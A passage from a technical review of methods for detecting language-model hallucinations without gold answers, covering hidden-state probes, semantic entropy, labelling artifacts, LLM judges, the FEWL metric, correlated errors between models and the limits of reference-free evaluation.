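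One experiment supports the idea that the probes detect uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages. But on the biomedical questions, some very high AUROCs for predicting entropy probably arise because the probe recognises the type of question. Many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which limits how much the samples can vary.

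The probes worked almost as well on the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could use the probes to decline a question, or to search for evidence before answering it.

### Flagging invented names and dates

Most of this research used short answers, where one score per answer is enough. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token of a long answer. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because an entity has a clear beginning and end, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

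The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. It marked the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Training treated the last two labels as hallucinations, so an obscure but real court case could count as one. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

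They trained probes on about 25,000 labelled answers for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and on 2,000 answers each for Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Some were plain linear probes, and others added LoRA, a set of small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
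|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical tests are the most encouraging because the training data included neither subject. On the other three models, probes with LoRA scored 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many training examples they had.

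Part of the probes' lead over semantic entropy may come from the labels. Claude supplied the labels for both training and testing on long answers, so a probe that learned to reproduce Claude's mistakes would score higher. Semantic entropy is not trained on labels, so it could not benefit in this way. Claude makes enough errors for this to matter, but the effect probably doesn't explain all of the linear probe's lead of 0.16 to 0.27.

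A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can also be unreliable in use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the best probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones on LongFact. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, more than half of the probe's flags would be wrong. Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B from answering risky SimpleQA questions. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose, but reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical.

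Focusing on entities also misses false relations between them. In "Marie Curie died in Paris", the person and the city are real, but she didn't die there. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes may catch some of these errors, but Obeso and colleagues list relational errors as a limitation.

Another drawback of LoRA is that it changes the model it monitors, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. Obeso and colleagues kept the changes to Llama-3.1-8B very small by penalising any change in its output probabilities during training, and reached an AUROC of 0.89.

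### How overlap labels inflated the scores

*The Illusion of Progress* covers other detectors and simple length baselines as well as perplexity, which lost much of its AUROC when a judge model replaced ROUGE-L as the labeller. Denis Janiak and colleagues collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to more than 11,000 questions in three datasets. They labelled each answer twice, once by whether its ROUGE-L score against the gold answer reached 0.3, and once using GPT-4o-mini as a judge with access to the gold answer. People had found the judge much more accurate than ROUGE-L.

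The two sets of labels differ greatly. When Mistral answered real Google queries without example answers in the prompt, 7.8% of its answers were labelled correct by overlap and 39.0% by the judge. Mistral tended to reply in full sentences, which lowers ROUGE-L scores.

The table gives each detector's AUROC under both sets of labels, averaged over the three datasets. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states vary across several sampled answers. The last two rows are baselines that measure only length and rate longer answers as more likely to be hallucinated.

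| Detector | Llama: overlap → judge | Mistral: overlap → judge |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 → 0.760 | 0.782 → 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 → 0.686 | 0.817 → 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 → 0.725 | 0.737 → 0.570 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 → 0.643 | 0.908 → 0.644 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 → 0.680 | 0.864 → 0.645 |

Under the overlap labels, answer length alone beats every real detector on both models, because ROUGE-L penalizes long answers. EigenScore correlates with length at 0.83 on Llama's answers and 0.89 on Mistral's, and it scores much lower when the judge supplies the labels. Janiak and colleagues also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information. Four repetitions raised the AUROC on the Google queries from 0.852 to 0.964.

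The gaps mostly narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers, because the replies then looked more like the gold answers. For instance, Mistral's drop for semantic entropy shrank from 0.070 to 0.018.

Janiak and colleagues also conclude that answer length can match or beat sophisticated detectors, including semantic entropy. Their figures support this for most detectors but only weakly for semantic entropy. When the prompt included examples and the judge labelled the answers, the average length of ten samples scored 0.721 on Llama's answers and 0.713 on Mistral's, while semantic entropy scored 0.773 and 0.732. Across both prompts, both models and all three datasets, average length beat semantic entropy in one of twelve comparisons and tied in another. On Mistral's answers, however, it beat both EigenScore (0.694) and perplexity (0.635). Wrong answers were longer on average,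 perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake goes on to elaborate on it. A new detector should at least beat a word count, but many papers don't report that baseline.

The judge's labels are also imperfect because they count refusals as hallucinations. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 19% of the Google queries, and a detector that only flagged "I don't know" would have scored well on those queries.

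### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors work when a model makes the same mistake every time. They generated one answer at temperature 0 and 15 at temperature 0.5, and called an error consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested detectors separately on equal numbers of consistent and varying errors. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets.

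| Detector | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, tested on its training dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that the model repeated without variation. It can do worse than chance because correct answers sometimes vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than the errors. The probe results are more informative. Probes also did worse on these errors but stayed well above chance, so hidden states contain some sign of error that repeated answers don't reveal.

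Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors in nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, errors that varied between samples became much less common as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer errors overall, but sampling will miss a larger share of them. The share also depends on the temperature. A lower temperature makes any model more repetitive, so some errors that would vary at 1 will count as consistent at 0.5.

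A 2026 re-test of 14 methods by Kim and colleagues seems at first to contradict this. They reworded each question up to 30 times and changed the instructions and sampling settings. They called an error persistent if the model never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt under any of these conditions. The seven detectors that rely on uncertainty missed persistent errors about as often (34%) as errors that some rewording corrected (36%).

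Different definitions explain much of the discrepancy. A persistent error in this sense can be a different wrong answer each time, like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays, which sampling detects easily. Tan and colleagues count only errors where the wrong answer stays the same. Confusingly, Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for persistent errors, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary.

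The results were more worrying when Kim and colleagues also included an instruction that let the model say "I don't know". The model then admitted doubt on most of the questions behind persistent errors, and these errors fell from 36% to 4% of all wrong responses. On average, the detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained, but performance varied widely between methods, and those using internal signals did best. Under both sets of instructions, the detectors gave their highest scores to the questions on which the model admitted doubt, where users least need a detector because the model has already warned them.

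Kim and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the other experiments used models such as GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. These models don't work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, so the results are weak evidence about current reasoning models. Reasoning might remove careless mistakes that vary between samples and leave mostly errors the model repeats, which would make sampling less useful. Or it might lead the model to different conclusions on different attempts, which would expose more errors.

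### Variation without error

The premise can also fail when answers vary but none of them is wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. If ten such answers split evenly, the entropy is 0.69, the same as for an even split between two contradictory dates.

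The problem is worse for open-ended requests. A model asked ten times to recommend a novel may name ten different good ones. The semantic entropy is then 2.30, the highest possible value for ten samples, even though none of the answers is false. Statisticians distinguish uncertainty from a lack of knowledge from uncertainty inherent in the situation, such as when a question has many acceptable answers. Semantic entropy measures both together, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't try to separate them.

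Turning claims into narrow questions helps with biographies, because "Where was she born?" has one answer even if the order of the facts varies. It helps less with advice, interpretation or planning, where even a narrow question, such as which treatment to recommend, may have more than one reasonable answer. Sampling is therefore best suited to short factual claims, which are also the easiest to check with gold answers or a search.

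### Access and cost

The methods differ greatly in what they need from the model and how much work they add.

| Method | Access to the model | Labels for training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with a judge model | Text only | None | About 20 samples, and a judgement for every sentence and sample |
| Semantic entropy, discrete version | Text only | None | About 10 samples, and comparisons to group them |
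| HalluCounter | Text only | Yes | Several samples and a classifier |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities | None | Almost none |
| Probe for errors | Hidden states | Yes | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None, but about 10 samples per training question | Almost none |

The passages in the SelfCheckGPT tests had about eight sentences each, so checking one took 20 more passages and 160 judgements. Most of that work may be unnecessary, since using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human scores only from 0.78 to 0.76. Kossen and colleagues say semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating the answer alone. Long answers take more because each claim needs its own questions. With one question for each of the seven checkable claims in the Curie biography, the model would have to write 21 more answers, and a reasoning model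 would normally have to repeat its reasoning for each one.

That much computation is acceptable for a fixed test of 1,000 questions but hard to justify for every reply in a busy service. Probes need little enough computation for both, but the companies that sell access to the most capable models seldom let customers see hidden states. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes also worked on text written by a different model, with AUROCs usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the probed model's own text. An evaluator could therefore run a closed model's answer through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states, which requires one extra pass. The probes did worse on text from larger models, however, perhaps because a smaller model doesn't have the knowledge to recognise that an obscure detail is true.

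## Using other models in place of a gold answer

An evaluator can also ask a second model whether an answer is right. This is the easiest reference-free method to set up, because it takes one prompt and doesn't require a source, search or access to hidden states. But the second model can rely only on what it learned in training, so its verdicts are limited by its knowledge of the subject.

### A judge with only the question and the answer

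*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers with no clear human verdict, and five of the six models judged the rest. Because the judges had answered the same questions themselves, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

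The table gives each judge's kappa with the human verdicts, with no reference and with a human-written one.

| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference → human reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference → human reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
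| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge did poorly on questions it had itself got wrong. Human references raised agreement on these questions to at least 0.56, so the judges could mark them once they had the correct answer. With human references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B also agreed with people more than the larger GPT-4o did without them.

Asking the judge to write its own reference doesn't solve the problem. In a version of the test where GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from two, using its own answer as the reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. A wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall kappa was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that people had deliberately altered to be wrong.

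A model can still write useful references if people check them. Kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had verified, close to the 0.69 with human-written references. The checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 references that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

### Stronger judges

These judges are now old, and a better model can answer more questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 5.5 on 755 questions about solar cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 experimental records. Six systems built on the small model Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

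| Judge | What it saw besides question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gold answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gold answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% | 0.673 |
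| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% | 0.226 |
| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 0.087 |

Without the gold answer, Claude still judged 84.9% of answers correctly, but a judge that rejected every answer would have scored 79.6%. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and point out that researchers usually validate judges by raw agreement alone.

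The reported accuracy of 20.8% in the row for Claude with retrieved material is almost exactly right, but only because Claude rejected about as many correct answers as it accepted wrong ones. At the same error rates, these mistakes would not cancel on a set with a different share of correct answers. If 80% of the answers were correct, the reported accuracy would be about 55%. An evaluator can correct for known error rates statistically, but measuring them requires labelled answers.

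Claude's errors also varied between systems. One of the six systems could run queries on the database, and it answered correctly 52.6% of the time. Without the gold answer, Claude accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers and estimated the system's accuracy at 66.4%. Showing Claude the queries and their results reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 26.0%. Claude then caught mistakes such as a query that computed a mean instead of a median, but it missed others.

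As a judge, Qwen3-14B ranked the systems almost at random. Its top-ranked system answered from memory with no retrieval and was right only 4.2% of the time, yet the judge accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers. That system was also Qwen3-14B, so it and the judge probably shared many factual errors.

These results are close to a worst case, because few people will ask a judge for the median of several hundred measurements, and no judge could be expected to answer correctly. But they show that a much stronger judge has the same weakness once the questions go beyond its knowledge. Eight retrieved passages hardly helped because they can't establish a statistic that depends on hundreds of papers.

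When the supplied text does settle the matter, showing it to the judge helps more than using a better judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had three judges check claims with and without the source. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best one without it. In one example, a system answered that its passages didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious reply passed it three times, but flagged it after seeing the passages, one of which gave a price range.

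Kumar and colleagues also found that a gold answer helped on single-answer questions but hurt on news summaries. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained by providing the article. An article can have many acceptable summaries, so a judge that compares one with another may flag harmless differences.

Judges without a reference are often too lenient. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, by Kranti and Vajjala (2026), covers three languages. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that ratings changed from run to run and bunched near the top of the scale. Judges aren't always lenient, though. Claude rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers.

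### Judging as solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple model of why judges depend on their own knowledge. They assume that a judge without a reference works out its own answer and passes any answer that matches it. Let $c$ be the probability that the judge's own answer is right, and let $\rho$ be the probability that, when the answer under review is wrong, the judge arrives at the same wrong answer. The judge then passes a share $c$ of correct answers and a share $\rho$ of wrong ones, which gives

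$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c - \rho)$$

Suppose a question has four options and the judge is right 70% of the time. If its errors are independent of the other model's and spread evenly over the three wrong options, $\rho$ is 0.3/3 = 0.1 and the AUROC is 0.80. If the judge shares more of the other model's mistakes and $\rho$ rises to 0.4, the AUROC falls to 0.65. At $\rho$ = 0.7, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance, even though the judge still answers most questions correctly.

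Two independent mistakes in open-ended answers rarely match, so Chen and colleagues expect $\rho$ to be close to zero. That seems optimistic when the mistakes are popular misconceptions.

The model applies only to questions that have a single answer and are about as hard to check as to answer. The second condition does not always hold, since a judge can spot a wrong unit or an invalid step in a proof without solving the whole problem. In the experiments, judges performed at chance on research mathematics but were useful on factual questions and graduate-level science.

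AUROC can overestimate how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones. Models get easy questions right more often, so a judge that ignored the answer and scored only how easy the question looked would still have an AUROC above 0.5. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes this effect.

### FEWL

FEWL, the inexpensive metric from Wei and colleagues, replaces the gold answer with answers from several "reference models". The difficulty is deciding which reference model to trust. Wei and colleagues reason that an answer known to be wrong is easier to produce than one known to be right, and that a model with expertise should disagree with the wrong answers.

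Consider the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?" Each reference model $h_i$ writes an answer. A language model such as GPT-3.5 then writes a set of intentionally wrong (IW) answers, such as "Watermelon seeds are poisonous", and a corrected (CO) version of each, here a statement that eating the seeds carries no threat of poisoning. Their prompt asks for 25 such pairs. A program measures how similar each reference model's answer is to the answers in both sets, and computes

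$$r_i = \max_k \text{Sim}(h_i(x), \text{CO}_k) - \max_k \text{Sim}(h_i(x), \text{IW}_k) \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r_i$ is the model's expertise score and $\lambda_i$ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. If a reference model answers "nothing happens", its answer should resemble a correction and the model should get a high weight. A model that warns of poisoning should get a low weight.

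FEWL also includes a "laziness penalty" for giving similar answers to different questions. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a language model answers "Red, Green, and Blue" when asked for the primary colours in the RYB colour system, which painters use. It gives the same answer, this time correctly, when asked about the RGB system, which screens use. The model has probably associated one familiar phrase with the whole topic.

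To compute the penalty, the program finds $K$ questions $x_k$ similar to the original and collects the reference models' answers to them. The score for an answer $y$ is

$$\text{FEWL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g\big(\lambda_i\,\text{Sim}(y, h_i(x))\big) - g\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{Sim}(y, h_i(x_k))\Big)\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of reference models and $g(v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(v)$ compresses large values. A higher score means a better answer.

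Wei and colleagues describe the penalty as lowering a lazy reference model's expertise, but the formula doesn't quite match that explanation. It compares the model's answers to other questions with $y$ rather than with each other, so it penalises the answer under test for resembling them.

An invented example with the RYB question shows how the parts combine. Reference model A answers correctly, and B and C answer "red, green and blue". The expertise scores of A, B and C are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4, which give weights of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. Identical answers have a similarity of 1, and different answers have a similarity of 0.4. All three models correctly answer the one similar question, which is about screens.

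| Answer under test | Average similarity, equal weights | Average similarity, expertise weights | FEWL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red, yellow and blue" | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.07 |
| "Red, green and blue" | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.28 |

With equal weights, the two mistaken models outweigh the correct one. The expertise weights put the correct answer ahead, and the penalty increases its lead because the wrong answer is identical to the answers about screens.

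This method depends on the deliberately wrong answers actually being false. If the model that writes them wrongly classes watermelon seeds as poisonous, it may list "the seeds are harmless" as a wrong answer, and reference models that make the same mistake will then get higher weights.

### How well FEWL worked

The main test used 940 questions from the CHALE dataset, which supplies a sound answer and a hallucinated one for each. To save time, Wei and colleagues took several answers from a single reference model instead of one answer from each of several models. FEWL gave the sound answer the higher score in 73.2% of pairs with GPT-4 as the reference model and in 70.4% with GPT-3.5. Measuring similarity to a single unweighted answer from the same model gave 65.9% and 62.9%. Guessing would score 50%, so FEWL was a real improvement, but it was still wrong about more than a quarter of the pairs.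 These reference models are long obsolete, and newer ones would presumably do better.

It is less clear why the penalty works. When Wei and colleagues replaced the similar questions with random ones, FEWL did slightly better, at 73.3% with GPT-4 and 71.3% with GPT-3.5. Random questions can't reveal a superficial grasp of the topic, so the penalty may instead work by lowering the scores of vague answers that resemble almost anything. With random questions, the expertise weights added only about half a percentage point to GPT-4's result, compared with over three points with similar questions.

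In another test, FEWL ranked five models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA in the same order as their "true" figures, which ran from 0.30 for Flan-T5-base down to 0.20 for text-davinci-003. The column heading calls these figures non-hallucination rates, but the caption defines them as error rates, which would mean FEWL ranked the models exactly backwards. The heading is more likely to be right, because the caption gives GPT-4 a figure of 0.83 on the same measure and the text elsewhere gives GPT-4's accuracy as 83%. On that reading, all five models were close to guessing, since each question had five options.

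### The ranking theorem

Wei and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, FEWL gives its highest average score to the best model. Let $A^*$ be the model that would score highest if the evaluator used gold answers, and let $A$ be any other model under test. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{FEWL}(A^*)] \ge \mathbb{E}[\text{FEWL}(A)]$$

One premise is that each reference model's expertise is the same for every question. This is in tension with FEWL's design, which weights the models separately for each question because their knowledge differs. Wei and colleagues defend the premise for tests confined to one narrow subject. They also point out that GPT-4's weight exceeded 0.9 on 95 of 100 TruthfulQA questions, after an adjustment that sharpens the differences between weights.

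The theorem also requires all the models to choose from the same set of possible answers. This is fairly harmless, since they can still give different answers.

The main premise is conditional independence, $h_i \perp A \mid A^*$. Given the best model's answer, the reference model's answer must provide no further information about the answer of the model under test.

The proof starts from the expected score against one reference model. With the best possible comparison function, this score equals a form of mutual information, $I_f(A; h_i)$, which measures how much one model's answers reveal about the other's. Under conditional independence, $h_i$ and $A$ are linked only through $A^*$. By the data processing inequality, information can't increase along such a chain, so $I_f(A; h_i) \le I_f(A^*; h_i)$. Multiplying these inequalities by the constant weights and summing over the reference models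 gives the theorem.

The theorem doesn't cover the order of the other models, and it allows ties for first place. The proof also assumes the best possible comparison function, but the program uses a fixed measure of similarity.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose a reference model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator scores other models by counting how many of their answers match the reference model's. A perfect model matches on 80. A model that also gets 80 right, but makes independent errors, matches on about 65, so the perfect model scores higher, as the theorem predicts. But a model that makes the same 20 mistakes as the reference model matches on all 100 and scores higher than the perfect model.

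### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

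The random baseline exaggerates the excess somewhat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even people who learned the subject separately would tend to choose them. The cause hardly matters to an evaluator, since a shared error looks like confirmation either way. In the example with 100 questions, if two models give the same answer to 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the imperfect model scores higher than the perfect one once 13 of its 20 errors fall on questions that the reference model also misses.

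Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, despite having no publicly stated connection. If accurate models still share more errors today, choosing the strongest available judge raises both $c$ and $\rho$ in Chen and colleagues' formula.

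Kim, Garg and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked the errors they shared as correct. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. This is a serious limitation for anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge.

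### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human reference narrowed it. A model that has learned a false statement will both write it and accept it, which could explain this pattern even if judges had no preference for their own style. But style may also play a part. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research that links the preference to how familiar a text is to the judge, whichever model wrote it.

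Giving judges reference answers seems to remove much of their self-preference. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) gave its judges gold answers and found no significant self-preference. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-literacy knowledge in English and Kiswahili, also found no meaningful effect among three recent judges. It measured how often each judge passed an answer that the other two failed, and compared the rate for answers from the judge's own company with the rate for other answers. This method can detect a bias that only one judge has, but not a mistake that two or three judges share.

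### Panels of judges

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences and can cancel out independent errors. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If half of each judge's errors instead come from questions that mislead all three, the majority is right about 87% of the time. That is still better than a single judge, but roughly three quarters of the majority's remaining errors are unanimous, so checking for disagreement among the judges won't catch them.

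Real panels can do worse than this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language-model judges with a cheaper automatic judge. On 92 medical items that the cheaper judge got wrong, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent errors. The panel's middle verdict didn't beat the most accurate single judge on any dataset, and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points. The comparison favours the single judge, because it was picked using the same data. An evaluator without labels wouldn't know which judge was best, and a panel at least avoids relying on the worst.

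Some evidence also favours panels of judges. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, three judges together agreed with people at a kappa of 0.79, though the judges had gold answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge. The variety of the judges probably matters more than how many there are, and using models from different companies doesn't guarantee variety.

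### When a metric becomes a target

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, make a more general objection. A reference-free metric takes an input $x$ and an output $y$ and returns a score $M(x, y)$. A program could therefore search for the output with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y M(x, y)$$

A model that scores outputs without a gold answer does the same task as the models under test. The outputs it would choose itself get the top score by definition, and any output that improves on them scores lower. A metric that uses gold answers avoids this because the model under test doesn't have the gold answer when it generates its output.

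They tested the argument on machine translation and summarisation. One translation metric, Prism-src, scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". For a sentence about a man with a bad hangover, the human translation scored −1.6. A translation that gave him "one powerful cat" scored higher, at −0.4.

For another metric, COMET-QE, Deutsch and colleagues generated several translations and kept the one that scored highest. On German to English, this raised the score to 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competing system. When judged against human translations, outputs chosen in these ways were often average or worse. They also used the outputs that each metric scored highest as gold answers. Scoring systems by similarity to these outputs gave nearly the same results as the original metrics, with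 average correlations of 0.88 to 0.95.

"On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" concludes that researchers should use reference-free metrics to diagnose a model's behaviour, not to measure progress. That is probably too strict as a general rule. The mathematics shows that someone can optimise against any such metric, but not that the result will be bad, since a perfect metric would give its highest score to a perfect answer. How bad the result is depends on the metric's errors, and the metrics tested in the paper are old and much weaker than current judges. The paper also used other automatic metrics, rather than people, to assess the optimised outputs. It accepts that some qualities, including whether a summary is faithful to its source, have no obvious need for a reference.

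The danger grows with the amount of optimisation. Wei and colleagues used FEWL to choose the best of several existing answers to each TruthfulQA question, then trained a small model on the chosen answers. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 71.6% of the time, close to the 76.4% achieved by training on answers chosen with the true labels. Selection could do only limited damage because it couldn't produce new answers that exploited FEWL's mistakes.

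Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work repeatedly using a judge's feedback. The task was to follow explicit instructions, such as a length limit, but the judge saw the output without the instructions. The share of instructions that the output satisfied fell with each round, from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without any feedback, the share rose to 87%.

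## Errors that escape reference-free methods

The four families of methods miss different kinds of error, so an evaluator can catch more errors by combining them. Several families can still miss the same error, as five invented cases illustrate.

Reference-free methods can miss several kinds of error. Suppose a model tells someone to wait 24 hours before reporting a missing relative. Police want to hear at once, but the 24-hour rule is a common misconception that many models could have learned, so comparing their answers may not reveal the error. Another model summarises a leaflet that misprints a medicine's maximum dose as eight tablets a day instead of four, and repeats the misprint. A summary of another leaflet is accurate in every sentence but omits the warning against taking the medicine with blood thinners. Another answer gives a private person's birthday, which no accessible page records.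 A detector can also miss an answer that gives a country's former prime minister as the current one, because the government changed last week, after the detector's training data ended.

| Case | Source | Retrieved evidence | Consistency and internal signals | Other models | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared misconception | Catches it unless the source repeats it | Catches it if the search finds a reliable page | Consistency misses it, probes may catch it | Miss it if they share it | Catches it if the writer looked it up |
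| Faithful summary of a false source | Misses it | Catches it if a correct page exists | Usually miss it | Catch it only if they know the dose and the prompt asks about truth | Catches it unless the writer relied on the same leaflet |
| Omitted warning | Misses it unless the method also looks for the source's facts in the answer | Misses it | Miss it | Usually miss it | Catches it if it includes the warning |
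| No evidence | Flags it, true or false | Cannot settle it | Consistency catches it if the date varies | Can only guess, but may disagree | Can only be "unanswerable" |
| Later event | Catches it if the source is recent | Catches it if the search is up to date | Usually miss it | Miss it, and may flag the right name | Catches it if someone has updated it |

### Misconceptions and false sources

Suppose a model states that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. A source check will flag this false rule as contradicted if the prompt includes police guidance, or as unsupported if the source is unrelated. A web search should find the guidance too, but it may also find pages that repeat the misconception. A judge model that learned the rule from the same pages will accept it.

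Comparing repeated answers fails to catch a misconception that a model has learned well, because the model will give it every time. Hidden states may not help much either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that they mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and a misconception is stored in the same way as a fact. That conclusion seems too pessimistic in general, since the probes Tan and colleagues tested stayed above chance on errors that a model repeated. Only 23% of the papers Kim and colleagues audited treat detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty, so the problem has probably had too little attention.

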